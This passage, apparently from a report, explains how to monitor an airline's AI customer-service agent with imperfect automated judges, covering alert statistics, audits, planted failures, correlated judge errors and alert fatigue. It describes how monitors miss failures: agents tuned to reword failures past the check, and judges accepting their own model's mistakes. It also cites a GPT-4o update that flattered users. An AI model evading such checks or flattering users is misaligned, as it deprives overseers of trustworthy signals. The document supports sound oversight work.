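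The estimates become especially unstable when labels are scarce. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but uses the human labels to restrict the error rates to a plausible range. This can add some bias but reduce random error. The method lowered mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, by up to about 9% compared with the simpler methods tested. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. If squared error falls in proportion to the number of labels, a 30% reduction has the same effect as about 43% more labels. That is useful, but the airline would need roughly a hundred times as many labels to reduce its standard error from 0.54 points to 0.05.

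### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used rate alerts in daily operation for over a year. Its system measures content posted by users, not the output of AI agents, but the statistical problem is similar. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy, so each violating image counts in proportion to its views.

Each day the system draws a random sample weighted toward content that many people saw and that other software scores as risky. A language model that can also read images labels the sample according to the written policy. The system then gives less weight to the items it was more likely to pick, so that the sample still represents all views of the content. The airline could do the same by sampling conversations about refunds ten times as often as others and counting each as a tenth of a conversation. At Pinterest,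 adding the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

The system averages the results over seven days and pages the person on call when the weekly change exceeds a limit set for each policy. Dobi and colleagues base the limit on the smallest change the system would detect 80% of the time. For three typical policies, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, that change was 5% to 6.5% from the usual level. By the same formula, the airline could detect a rise in failures from 0.5% to about 0.63% by comparing two weeks of full traffic, or to about 0.9% with a 10% sample. These are best-case figures because they assume the days vary independently.

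After an alert, Pinterest's system labels the same items again, and experts review the violations that contributed most to the change. Pinterest accepts the change as real only after this review. If the labelling model turns out to be biased, staff remeasure its error rates and recalculate the figures for the affected days.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The airline's false positive rate is 77% of its measured rate, so by this rule the airline should always use the correction. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how much labelling errors affect its results.

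### Control charts and cumulative sums

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart to address the same problem in factories. The chart plots a measurement over time, with limits typically set three standard deviations above and below its usual level. For the airline's full traffic, the limits would be about 572 and 723 flags a day. If failures doubled, the count would almost certainly cross the upper limit on the first day. A sudden drop below the lower limit may mean that the check has stopped working.

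According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistical software maker SigmaXL, a chart with these limits gives a false alarm about once every 370 points. The chart is slow to detect small changes, though, because it uses only one day's count at a time. With a 10% sample, the upper limit would be 89 flags. If failures doubled, the daily count would exceed that limit on only about 15% of days, so the airline would wait nearly a week on average for an alert.

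A cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, finds small lasting changes sooner. Each day it subtracts the normal count and a small allowance from the number of flags, then adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. For the 10% sample, the airline might use a normal count of 65, an allowance of 4 and an alert limit of 38, which would give about as few false alarms as the control chart's upper limit.

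| Day | Flags | Flags minus 69 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 62 | −7 | 0 |
| 1 | 76 | +7 | 7 |
| 2 | 85 | +16 | 23 |
| 3 | 74 | +5 | 28 |
| 4 | 83 | +14 | 42 |

The cumulative-sum test raises an alert on day 4, although no day came near the control chart's limit of 89. Its advantage over the control chart is larger for smaller changes. SigmaXL calculates that a control chart takes 44 points on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, while a cumulative-sum test takes about ten. On the airline's full traffic, a rise of that size would be from 250 to about 293 failures a day.

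The airline could instead add more rules to its control chart, such as an alert after several moderately high days in a row. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, another software maker's guide, warns that these rules speed up detection but greatly increase false alarms. But a small permanent rise in the false positive rate will eventually trigger a cumulative-sum test too, just as a rise in failures would.

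### Fast alerts, slow alerts and error budgets

Statistical tests show whether a rate has changed, but not whether the change is urgent. Software companies often judge urgency with an error budget, the number of failures they will tolerate over a period. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how its teams set a reliability target for each quarter and release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. If failures use up the budget, the team pauses releases and works on reliability.

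The size of the budget also determines how quickly someone has to respond. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or reliability targets) recommends paging someone if a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. If it uses 10% in three days, a ticket for the next working day is enough. A simpler rule can produce too many alerts. In Google's example, a service with a monthly success target of 99.9% that sends an alert after any ten-minute period with 0.1% errors could send 144 alerts a day and still meet the target.

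Suppose the airline tolerates failures in 0.6% of conversations, or 9,000 over 30 days. Google's rules would then work as follows.

| Period | Failures that trigger an alert | Normal number | After failures double | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 180 | about 10 | about 21 | Page someone |
| 6 hours | 450 | about 63 | 125 | Page someone |
| 3 days | 900 | 750 | 1,500 | Open a ticket |

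If failures doubled, the system would open a ticket within about 14 hours but never page anyone. That is reasonable if most of the failures are misquoted baggage rules. The airline would want a separate, much smaller error budget for refunds sent to the wrong account.

Google's method assumes that the service can count its errors directly, while the airline has to estimate failures from flags. If the airline counted every flag as a failure, it would appear to use its budget at more than twice the permitted rate every day, even with an agent that met the target. Even the corrected three-day estimate would vary by about 74 failures by chance, and the ticket limit is only 150 above the normal number, so chance would sometimes trigger a ticket. An increase in false positives could also make the budget appear used up and halt improvements to an agent with no fault. The airline should therefore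 read a sample of the flags before it stops releases.

Some companies already apply error budgets to agents. Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, describes in *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?* how it turns judges' verdicts into pass rates, with a separate target for each kind of behavior, such as staying grounded in the source or doing what the user asked. For example, a groundedness score of four or more on a one-to-five scale might count as a pass. This is a vendor's account of its own practice, and it doesn't test whether the resulting alerts are right.

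### Watching many rates at once

Separate targets for each behavior make an alert easier to interpret, but every additional chart adds false alarms. If the airline ran five checks and charted each one for ten topics in four languages, it would have 200 charts. With one false alarm per chart every 370 days, the airline would get a false alarm about every two days. To reduce that to one a year across all the charts, it would have to widen the limits from three standard deviations to about 4.4.

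Each chart would also cover much less traffic. If conversations were evenly divided, each combination of topic and language would have 1,250 a day and about 16 flags from the airline's original check, with a standard deviation of 4. If failures doubled in every topic and language, each chart would gain fewer than four flags, which would be hard to notice, although the overall count would rise by 5.8 standard deviations.

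The separate charts are better for detecting a problem concentrated in one group. Suppose a mistranslated help page causes 25 extra failures a day, all in Spanish conversations about baggage. The check would raise about 15 extra flags a day, which is only 0.6 standard deviations on the overall chart but 3.7 on the chart for that group. With the wider limits, the group's chart would probably still miss the problem on the first day, but a cumulative-sum test would detect it soon afterwards.

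The airline could therefore page people only for large changes in the overall rate and for its most dangerous kinds of failure, and put alerts from the smaller groups in a daily queue. After an overall alert, the group charts would also help staff decide where to look first. Pinterest uses its daily sample this way, breaking down a change by country, by the age of the content and by the part of the site where people saw it.

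## Measuring the failures that checks miss

The best way for the airline to estimate how many failures its check misses depends on why they escape.

### Three gaps in coverage

A failure can go undetected because no check ran on the conversation, no check covers that kind of failure, or a check that covers it gave the wrong result.

| Gap | Example at the airline | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
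| Unexamined traffic | The check runs on a random tenth of conversations, and about 225 of the day's 250 failures are in the rest | Checking more conversations |
| No check for this kind of failure | The agent gives bad visa advice, and no check covers visas | A new check |
| Wrong verdict | A judge reads a misquoted refund rule and passes it | A better check or a lower threshold |

A company that says "we check 100% of conversations" can still miss failures. The airline's check examines all 50,000 conversations and misses 100 failures.

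A vendor's sensitivity figure can also mislead because it covers only the kinds of failure in the vendor's test set. If invented policies are half of the airline's failures, and a check catches 90% of those but no other kind, it catches 45% of all the airline's failures.

### Auditing unflagged conversations

The most direct method is to have reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that the check passed. About 0.2% of these contain a failure, so a reviewer has to read roughly 500 to find one. At $2 a review, each failure found costs about $1,000.

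A small audit therefore shows little. Suppose reviewers spend 15 hours reading 300 unflagged conversations and find no failures. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the airline can conclude that the rate is probably below 1%. But at a rate just below 1%, the check would still miss almost 500 failures a day and catch less than a quarter of all failures. At the actual rate of 0.2%, reviewers would find no failures in more than half of such audits.

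If an audit of n conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To estimate the check's sensitivity, the airline needs a much larger audit. Reading 5,000 unflagged conversations would find about ten failures, which would give an estimated sensitivity of between 45% and 76%. This would cost $10,000, though the airline could spread the work over 50 days at 100 conversations a day.

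Three minutes per conversation may also be optimistic. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), annotators took about 20 minutes per customer-service trace, even though they only assessed errors that model judges had already flagged. At that pace, an audit of 300 conversations would take 100 hours. To save work, the annotators skipped traces with no flags, so the dataset can be used to measure the judges' precision but not their sensitivity.

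Checking the errors that two judges report on the same traces can still show which judge is more sensitive. Because both judges face the same errors, the ratio of their confirmed catches equals the ratio of their sensitivities. On the customer-service traces, annotators fully confirmed 217 error reports from one judge and 129 from another, so the first was about 68% more sensitive, although nobody knows how many errors both missed.

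An audit also misses failures that reviewers can't recognize. A reviewer who relies on the outdated help page will pass the 23 kg answer, and one who can't see the fraud team's records will pass a voucher that those records rule out.

### Reading suspicious conversations more often

Reviewers find more failures per hour if they concentrate on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 5,000 unflagged conversations closest to the threshold contain 60 of the 100 missed failures. If reviewers read 500 of those 5,000 and 500 of the other 44,352, they will find about six failures on average, compared with two in a simple random sample of 1,000.

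To estimate the total, the airline has to undo this weighting, as Pinterest does. Each failure found among the suspicious conversations counts as ten, and each one among the others counts as 89. Dobi and colleagues also give every item some chance of selection so that low-risk content isn't left out.

The weighted sample finds more failures but only slightly improves the estimate of the total. Its standard error is about 64 missed failures, compared with 70 for a simple random sample. The error remains large because each failure found among the less suspicious conversations adds 89 to the estimate, and reviewers will find one in some audits and none in others. The weighted sample would improve the estimate substantially only if nearly all the missed failures were in the suspicious group, but it is still a good source of examples for improving the check.

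### Planting failures

The airline can also create failures and test whether its check catches them. Staff could alter sound traces by changing a refund amount, removing the passenger's consent, or replacing a successful payment with an error. If the check flags 120 of 200 altered traces, its sensitivity to these failures is 60%, give or take seven percentage points. Staff would have to read about 40,000 random conversations to find 200 natural failures.

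*BabelJudge* (2026) tests model judges this way, with nine kinds of alteration to agents' traces, such as swapping one tool's name for another or cutting the trace off halfway. The judge must choose between the altered trace and the original. This is probably easier than a live check, which never has a correct version for comparison.

The main weakness of planted failures is that they may not resemble real ones. For *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) made 12 versions of an agent for simulated customer service, several deliberately weakened by limits such as a cap on the number of steps. A free check of whether the conversation had finished normally ranked these versions slightly more accurately than a paid model judge, with correlations to verified success of 0.87 and 0.80. But when they tested 25 ordinary agent configurations, 96.5% of the 1,485 failed conversations had finished normally,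 so the free check caught only 3.5%.

The wording of a check also affects how many failures it catches. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for errors planted in chains of reasoning, and missing steps were the hardest to detect. The models caught 31% of these omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, at the same false positive rate. If the airline plants only the failures that its judge's prompt describes, it will overestimate how well the judge detects other failures. MagicSchool's severe test cases had a similar weakness.

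*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a model's ability to detect wrong answers depended strongly on the capability of the model that produced them. Failures from an older model may therefore be a poor test of a check on a newer agent's output.

Planted failures work best as a regular test of the check. If the check caught 120 of the 200 last month and catches 80 today, something has broken. Planted failures can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, so the airline still needs to read some ordinary conversations.

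### Estimating the total from two checks

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers have adapted this method to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a program.

Suppose the airline adds a second check. The first finds 150 failures, the second finds 125, and 75 of these are the same. The second check therefore found half of the failures that the first one did. If it also finds half of all failures, there must be 250 in total:

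total failures = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (150 × 125) / 75 = 250

The airline has to use confirmed failures here, not flags. False flags increase the count for each check but rarely coincide, so they make the estimate far too high. If the second check also wrongly flags 1% of sound conversations, independently of the first, the two checks will raise 648 and 623 flags and agree on only about 80. The formula would then give about 5,000 failures instead of 250.

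The formula also assumes that the checks miss failures independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle failures, they will mostly find the same obvious ones. The overlap might then rise from 75 to 110, for example, while each check still finds as many failures as before.

| | Independent misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both checks | 75 | 110 |
| Found by at least one | 200 | 165 |
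| Actually missed by both | 50 | 85 |
| Estimated total | 250 | about 170 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 50 | about 5 |

With shared blind spots, the airline would conclude that only about five failures a day escape both checks, when 85 do.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows how error rates and correlation combine:

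share missed by both = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the shares of failures that each check misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The airline's checks miss 40% and 50%. If their misses were uncorrelated, both checks would miss the same 20% of failures, or 50 a day. The shared blind spots in the table correspond to a correlation of 0.57. With a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine judges on a different task, both checks would miss about 74 failures a day, and the estimated total would be about 190.

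The estimate can also be too high. If one check specializes in refunds and the other in baggage, they will catch few of the same failures, even if together they catch most of them. If neither check can detect bad visa advice, the overlap provides no evidence that such failures exist.

A random audit avoids much of this problem because the check has no influence on which conversations reviewers read. If they read a random sample of all conversations without seeing the check's verdicts, the share of the failures they find that the check also flagged estimates its sensitivity. Reviewers overlook failures too, so the airline could have two people read the same sample separately. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the overlap method for two inspectors who each miss some defects. The method again assumes that the inspectors' errors are independent,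 but two reviewers who use the same outdated page will make the same mistake.

### What a second check is worth

If the airline reviews every conversation that either check flags, it catches 200 of the 250 failures when the checks miss failures independently, but only 165 when they tend to miss the same ones. In both cases, the second check adds about 493 false flags to the first check's 498, because only about five conversations get a false flag from both.

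If a review costs $2 and catching a failure is worth $40, the second check is worth having only when the two checks don't share blind spots. It then catches 50 more failures, worth $2,000, for about $1,090 in reviews. With shared blind spots, it catches only 15 more, worth $600, for about $1,020 in reviews. That loss would be smaller if both checks also wrongly flagged many of the same conversations, because reviewers read each conversation only once.

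The second check's sensitivity is 50% in both cases, so testing it alone wouldn't show whether to buy it. The airline has to run both checks on the same failures and count those that only the second one catches.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using judges from different companies may not prevent shared blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested over 350 models to see whether their errors differ. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. This baseline is somewhat low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

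Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate judges may therefore catch more failures individually, but adding a second one may catch fewer of the failures the first missed.

Most newer studies also find that judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges and found that their right and wrong verdicts held only about as much information as two independent votes. Replacing one or two redundant models with individually weaker ones made small panels of the most accurate judges more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

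Changing the type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with Jev, the cheap model that returns only probabilities. Where Jev was most confident in its errors, 96% of the other judges' verdicts repeated them, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a second judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect a different reading of the grading scale, since most of the judges graded more harshly than the human raters on most of the scales. The results still suggest that layered systems save money without catching many more failures.

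Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of mixing model families more directly. They trained classifiers on the activations of 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair matters far more than checking that its models come from different families.

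They also propose a test for shared errors that needs no human labels. Both models judge a statement and, separately, its opposite. If both models accept both, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11%.

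Some evidence suggests that a second judge could catch errors the first misses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding agents' traces. This is still more than chance would produce, since two independent judges that were each wrong 10% of the time would share only about 5% of their combined errors. The judges in this study had to verify specific requirements in long documents, which may have led to more oversights unique to one judge than short questions would.

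Human reviewers may identify a wider variety of problems than language models do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that language models tended to list the same limitations when they assessed scientific papers, while experts generally raised different, complementary ones.

### When the judge resembles the agent

If the airline's judge uses the same model as its agent, the judge may be more likely to accept the agent's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models, even though it wasn't told which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how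 convincing each model's errors were.

Asking the model to start again didn't solve the problem. When it answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. The models tested were small and worked with images, so the size of the effect may be different for text agents.

Studies of whether LLM judges favor agents from their own model family give mixed results. In customer-service tests, Bodhwani and colleagues found that a Claude judge favored Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), Ng, Hong and colleagues found that every judge they tested on complaint handling favored its own family most, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. But Pisupati and colleagues found no significant leniency toward related agents, and in *Benchmarking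 LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), one judge was harsher on its own family's failures.

Using a judge from another family is therefore a reasonable precaution, but the airline shouldn't assume that such a judge is independent. Giving the judge different evidence may matter more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent didn't use, and gives the example of an agent and a judge that agree because both rely on the same outdated source. A judge from any company will pass the 23 kg answer if it reads only the old help page.

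## Whether incomplete checks are worth running: the argument and its objections

The airline's check misses 100 failures a day, and a second check may miss most of the same ones. The argument for running such checks anyway has six premises:

1. Without the check, people would review few of the agent's conversations or none.
2. Flagged conversations contain more failures than randomly chosen ones.
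3. Many failures share a cause, so catching one can prevent many others.
4. The check catches a steady share of failures, so the number of flags shows when the agent gets worse, even if single failures escape.
5. Someone acts on the alerts.
6. Nobody treats the absence of a flag as proof that a conversation went well.

The check can be worth running even without premises 3 and 4, which only add to its benefits. Most of the objections are about how staff behave once the check is running, so they apply to premises 5 and 6.

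### What the airline would do without the check

Reading every conversation at $2 each would cost $100,000 a day. Even if the reviewers caught all 250 failures, the catches would be worth only $10,000 at $40 each. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at other organizations also have difficulty scaling human monitoring as a system spreads to more users.

The premise is weaker for agents that handle few conversations. An agent that holds 100 conversations a day produces about five hours of reading, which one employee can do. The premise is also weaker where an employee already approves each output, as an engineer does with suggested fixes. In both cases the company has a more thorough safeguard than the automated check, and it might stop using that safeguard once the check is running.

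Complaints can also reveal failures. Suppose passengers would have reported 50 of the 150 flagged failures early enough for the airline to fix them. The check then adds only the other 100 catches, which are still worth $4,000, about three times the $1,300 the airline spends on reading flags.

### Flags compared with random conversations

Of the 648 flagged conversations, 150 are failures, while 648 random conversations would contain about three. Reading either set takes about 32 hours, but catching the failures is worth $6,000 in the flagged set and about $130 in the random one.

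Every new check should have to pass this comparison, which the monitor that Gurram tested failed under stricter scoring.

A check can miss most failures and still be worth running. Suppose a much worse check raised the same 498 false flags but caught only 27 of the 250 failures, missing 89%. Reading its 525 flags would cost $1,050, and the catches would be worth $1,080. If running it also cost $560 a day, the earlier estimate for PolicyGuard's judge, it would have to catch 41 failures, or 16%, to cover its costs.

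### Faults that recur

Suppose a badly worded tool description makes the agent quote the wrong change fee in 40 conversations a day. If the check has a 30% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 escape is

0.7⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000006

or about 6 in 10 million. The check would raise 12 flags a day on average. If it ran during the conversations, and the faulty ones were spread evenly around the clock, the first flag would come after about two hours. Someone who read 648 random conversations a day, and never overlooked an error, would still see none of the 40 on 59% of days.

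Correcting one passenger's fee is worth $40, but correcting the tool description prevents 40 such failures a day, which is worth $1,600 a day. MagicSchool runs its checks mainly to prevent repeat failures. Rohlfs and colleagues write that the company wants to find rare failures so that it can change a prompt or constrain a conversation in response. Little published evidence shows how many faults companies find and fix this way, so the practical benefit is hard to estimate.

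The calculation also depends heavily on the check's verdicts being independent across conversations. If the agent gives nearly the same wrong answer each time, as with the outdated baggage allowance, the check will tend to give the same verdict each time. In the extreme case, an average detection rate of 30% could mean that the check always flags three faults in ten and never flags the other seven, however many conversations they affect. A second judge may not help, since judges tend to make the same errors.

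Recurrence also makes up for a good deal of human error in recognizing the true flags among hundreds of others. Suppose the airline has one reviewer, who reads 160 randomly chosen flags a day and recognizes 70% of the real failures among them. If the flags are independent, the chance that the reviewer recognizes none of the wrong fees is 12% in one day and about 1.4% over two days.

Reviewers can recognize individual failures but miss the fault that caused them, though. If four reviewers share the flags, each will see about three of the wrong fees in a day, mixed in with 159 other flags. They could each correct the fee, close the case and never learn that the others had done the same. The airline can make the pattern easier to see by grouping flags by topic, tool and source document.

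Rarer faults take longer to find. If a fault affects one conversation a day, the chance of at least one flag reaches 95% after nine days.

A check gets only one chance to catch a failure that happens once. If the agent emails a full passenger list to a stranger, a check with a 30% chance of flagging the message will probably miss it, and an overnight flag would come too late to stop the email. To prevent this failure, the airline needs a guard that blocks the message before it is sent, or an agent that can't open the passenger list. The check still helps if its alert comes in time to limit the damage, but it doesn't justify giving the agent access to the list.

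### Rate changes and tuning the agent to the check

The airline can see a doubling of failures in its flag count on the first day. Even a poor check can reveal the doubling, though more slowly. If the check caught only 20% of failures, a doubling would add about 48 flags a day. That is two standard deviations, which could easily be chance, but over a week the rise would reach 5.4 standard deviations if nothing else varied.

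The check's sensitivity has to stay the same, however, and the airline's own staff can change it without meaning to. Suppose managers judge the team that builds the agent by how many flags the agent gets. The team tries different prompts and keeps the ones that produce fewer flags. Some of those prompts prevent failures, but others only reword them so that the check misses them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

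In the worst case, the agent would still fail in 250 conversations a day, but the check's sensitivity would drop from 60% to 20%, and flags would fall to about 548 a day. Estimating the failure rate from those flags using the check's old error rates would give 0.16% instead of the true 0.5%, so the airline would wrongly conclude that failures had fallen by two thirds.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with its flattering GPT-4o update, which it both trained and judged partly by users' approval. MagicSchool runs the same risk because, according to Rohlfs and colleagues, it uses its evaluation platform to test new products before launch, judge whether changes helped, and monitor live use. If the company picks a version because it raises few flags, the same checks are likely to raise few flags after launch, whether or not that version is better.

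The airline should still use flags to improve the agent, since it would otherwise lose most of the benefit of finding recurring faults. Correcting the wrong fee in the tool description prevents failures whether or not a check is running. The danger comes from choosing between versions of the agent by their scores on the checks. The airline can guard against this by keeping one check that the agent's developers never use, and by having people read a random sample of conversations without seeing any check's results.

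### False alarms and the people who receive them

One participant in Rao and colleagues' NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Without a plan, even accurate flags are useless. At the airline, reading the flags costs about $1,300 a day, so staff must fix at least 33 of the 150 flagged failures, or 22%, for the reviews to cover their cost.

The best-known objection to incomplete checks is that false alarms wear people out until they stop responding to real ones. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours in total between August 2012 and July 2013 (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). Among alarms about the patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses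 took longer to respond to a potentially serious alarm when that patient's monitor had raised more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours.

Alarm fatigue could explain this result, but so could differences in workload or in how ill the patients were, which the sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for. It may also be sensible for a nurse to respond more slowly to a monitor that has just been wrong 80 times. A later study with the same lead author found that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action and that nurses took over ten minutes to respond on average, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017).

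*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, helps separate the possible causes. It analyzed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders about care such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

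Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no pattern of decline over the following months. These results suggest that the number of alerts per case and their repetition matter more than total workload or the passage of time. One result doesn't fit this pattern, because clinicians who received more drug-safety alerts per visit accepted more of the other reminders. The study was observational, and it couldn't show whether clinicians were right to dismiss the reminders.

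Alert fatigue occurs in more than one hospital and with more than one kind of alert. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some cases, staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

These findings apply only partly to the airline. A bedside alarm interrupts a nurse who is caring for someone else, while the airline's reviewers are paid to read flags and can take them from a queue. Also, 23% of the airline's flags point to a real failure, compared with 13% of the intensive-care alarms and 1% of the ward alarms. Not every company's flags are this reliable. MagicSchool's original precision in testing was 0.6%.

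The hospital studies suggest ways to reduce alert fatigue. If three checks flag the same conversation, the reviewer should see it once, with all three reasons. Twelve flags about the same wrong fee should form one item. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff blamed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment or had nothing to do with their job. A flag about a payment should therefore go to someone who can stop the payment. One person in that study reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were too poor for anyone to rely on. If nobody complains about a check, the reason may therefore be that everyone ignores it.

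### When reviewers rarely find anything

A related objection is that people overlook things they seldom find, even when they look carefully. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

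The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it's unlikely to explain the better result. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers the hospital had missed, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected them.

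*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets are rare, people become much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't reliably change. The effect was no weaker in professionals than in novices. It was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Many laboratory tasks give this feedback but people seldom get it at work, so the experiments may overstate the problem. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

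For the airline, this evidence mostly favors the check. A reviewer finds a failure in one out of 200 random conversations, but in about one out of four flagged ones. If the radiologists' error rates applied to the flags, reviewers would recognize between 105 and 132 of the 150 failures, and the reviews would still be worth several times their cost. The objection is stronger when precision is very low. After the airline improves its agent and precision falls to 3%, reviewers may begin to pass real failures because they have learned to expect false flags. The objection also applies to audits of unflagged conversations, where failures are rarer still, so these audits probably underestimate how many failures the check misses.

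Reading a transcript differs from searching an image, and the size of the effect could be quite different. A reviewer can compare the agent's sentence with the fare rule, and the flag can point to that sentence. Also, in most of the conditions Caruso and colleagues analyzed, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, which is more often than in the airline's random sample and far less often than in its flags.

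Planting known failures in the reviewers' queue may help them catch rare failures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added extra displays that contained a T and told them the answer afterwards. Airports already do something similar by projecting false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Other remedies have worked less well. Forcing people to wait before they answered didn't eliminate the tendency to miss rare targets, and showing them which areas they hadn't looked at didn't reduce it.

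In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. If the airline planted only wrong refund amounts, its reviewers might get better at noticing those but not bad visa advice. Ten varied examples a day would cost $20 to read and would also show how many failures reviewers overlook. Evans and colleagues suggest using planted cases for this kind of audit in hospitals.

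Planted cases may not be enough if the main problem is boredom. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links missed rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If the same is true of reviewers, shorter shifts might help more than better instructions.

### What the absence of a flag means

Before the check runs, a conversation has a one in 200 chance of containing a failure. If the check passes it, the chance is still about one in 494. A pass is therefore only mildly reassuring, and it gives no reassurance about kinds of failure that the check can't detect.

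People may rely too heavily on an incomplete check. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor something less carefully because a machine is monitoring it too. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often rely on automation they know to be flawed because it frees their attention for other tasks, and in one earlier study they did worse with an aid than without it. Conversely, people who expect a machine to be perfect may lose too much confidence in it after a few errors.

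Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 experiments for the US Federal Aviation Administration and estimated that people do better with an aid once it is right about 65% of the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between the benefit and the aid's sensitivity, false positive rate or precision.

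The 65% figure is hard to apply because the same check can score far above it or far too low to be useful, depending on which correct decisions are counted. Rein and colleagues also examined software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Its accuracy was above 72% when they gave it credit for a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below 39% when they did not. Similarly, the airline's check judges 98.8% of all conversations correctly, but if the airline leaves out the sound conversations that the check correctly passed, it is right in only 150 of 748 cases, or 20%.

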